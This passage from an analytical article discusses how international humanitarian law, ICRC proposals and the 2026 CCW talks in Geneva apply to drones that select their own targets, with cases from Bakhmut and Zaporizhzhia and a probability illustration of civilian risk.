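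Under Additional Protocol I, a defender has the same duties as an aggressor, because the preamble rules out any distinction based on the origin of a war or the causes the parties fight for. Kyiv may give more weight to a practical reason for care, which is that many of the civilians a wrong label endangers are Ukrainians living near the front or under occupation. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, which allows for shortages of people and time, so it doesn't hold Ukraine to peacetime standards. The ministry publicly says that a human decides, so it is fair to ask how that decision is made.

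### When the drone selects the target

All of this assumes that a person sees the target before the attack. If software on the drone selects the target, the last human decision comes before launch and covers an area, a type of target and a period of time. The person who approves the flight has to be confident that anything the software might select in that area will be a lawful target.

Approving a strike in which drones choose their own targets within an area is much harder than checking one picture. Suppose the area contains 20 vehicles that the software would label "truck", of which 18 are military and two belong to farmers. A drone that picks one at random has a 10% chance of hitting a farmer's vehicle. If the army sends ten drones and each chooses independently, the chance that at least one hits a farmer's vehicle is about 65%. A good classifier doesn't reduce this risk, because "truck"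 is the correct label for all 20.

Ukraine may already have carried out such an attack. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years ago ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Crews who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. If his account is accurate, the attack contradicts the rule the ministry now states, though it may have happened before the rule existed.

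In October 2026 Radio Svoboda headlined a report on the Ukrainian forces "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". The headline could describe a drone that chooses its own target or one that finishes an attack on a target a pilot has marked. The two are easy to confuse, and manufacturers have little reason to correct a buyer who assumes a drone has the more impressive ability.

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting, reports that Ukrainian investigators found the Russian military had programmed this drone and others like it with an approximate destination, such as a petrol station. Once there, software recognised objects such as propane tanks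 and steered the drone towards them without a pilot.

The investigators had recovered drones that failed to explode. The data on the drones was unencrypted, so the investigators could view images from the flights and work out from the code which targets the software was trained to recognise. The Times photographed the drone and its computing module, which used chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia replied that it doesn't sell the chips in Russia, but that they are easy to buy elsewhere and have many uses.

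Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russia as reckless, and a chip alone would prove little. The code and stored images are much stronger evidence that the drone could choose its final target, but they don't show that its software misidentified anything. It may have recognised a propane tank correctly, then missed and hit a wall, as a remotely piloted drone also can.

The worst decision in the Zaporizhzhia attack was probably a person's choice of a petrol station in a city as the drone's destination. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so the planners needed a specific military reason to attack this one. Even if they had one, they couldn't know who would be filling up when the drone arrived, and nobody who could have called it off was watching.

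The ICRC's proposals would rule out both attacks. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers. That prohibition would cover the drones at Bakhmut. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A petrol station can only be a military objective because of how people use it, and that use can change before the drone arrives.

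### What the UN decision covers

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in Geneva to spend the next two years working on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed to "elaborate" the instrument because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). They left open whether it will be legally binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

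The decision changes nothing at the front for now. The parties adopt texts by consensus, so any of them can block one. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The expert group's draft of December 2025 defined the systems covered by the talks as ones that include a weapon and can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Avengers finds objects in video and alerts an operator. It doesn't engage targets, so on this definition it falls outside the talks.

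The boundary is less clear for attack drones. On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that normally waits for an operator to click "confirm" could therefore still count as an autonomous weapon if a crew can switch that step off. Requiring human confirmation would then be one way of using the weapon and would not exempt it from the rules.

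The definition excludes systems when people have chosen the target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but includes systems that choose targets within a category. It would therefore cover a drone that searches an area for any tank, but not one that a pilot has locked onto a particular tank. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to be covered, since its software chose the tank to hit at the petrol station, but Russia could argue that its planners had selected that particular station.

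Ireland warned that the exception creates a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a group of targets becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in it. This wording would make the exception much narrower. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

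Software that only advises has had far less attention than autonomous weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that such decision-support systems raise issues that the talks on autonomous weapons have explored too little or not at all, and recommended research on them. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez warned in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2024) that armies were hastily adopting AI to help select targets while the debate centred on autonomous weapons.

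Governments could add advisory software to the new instrument, but that would probably make agreement harder, since many more armies use such software. The expert group's draft contains measures that would suit VEZHA, including realistic testing, understandable screens and steps against automation bias. Ukraine could adopt them for its operators without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.
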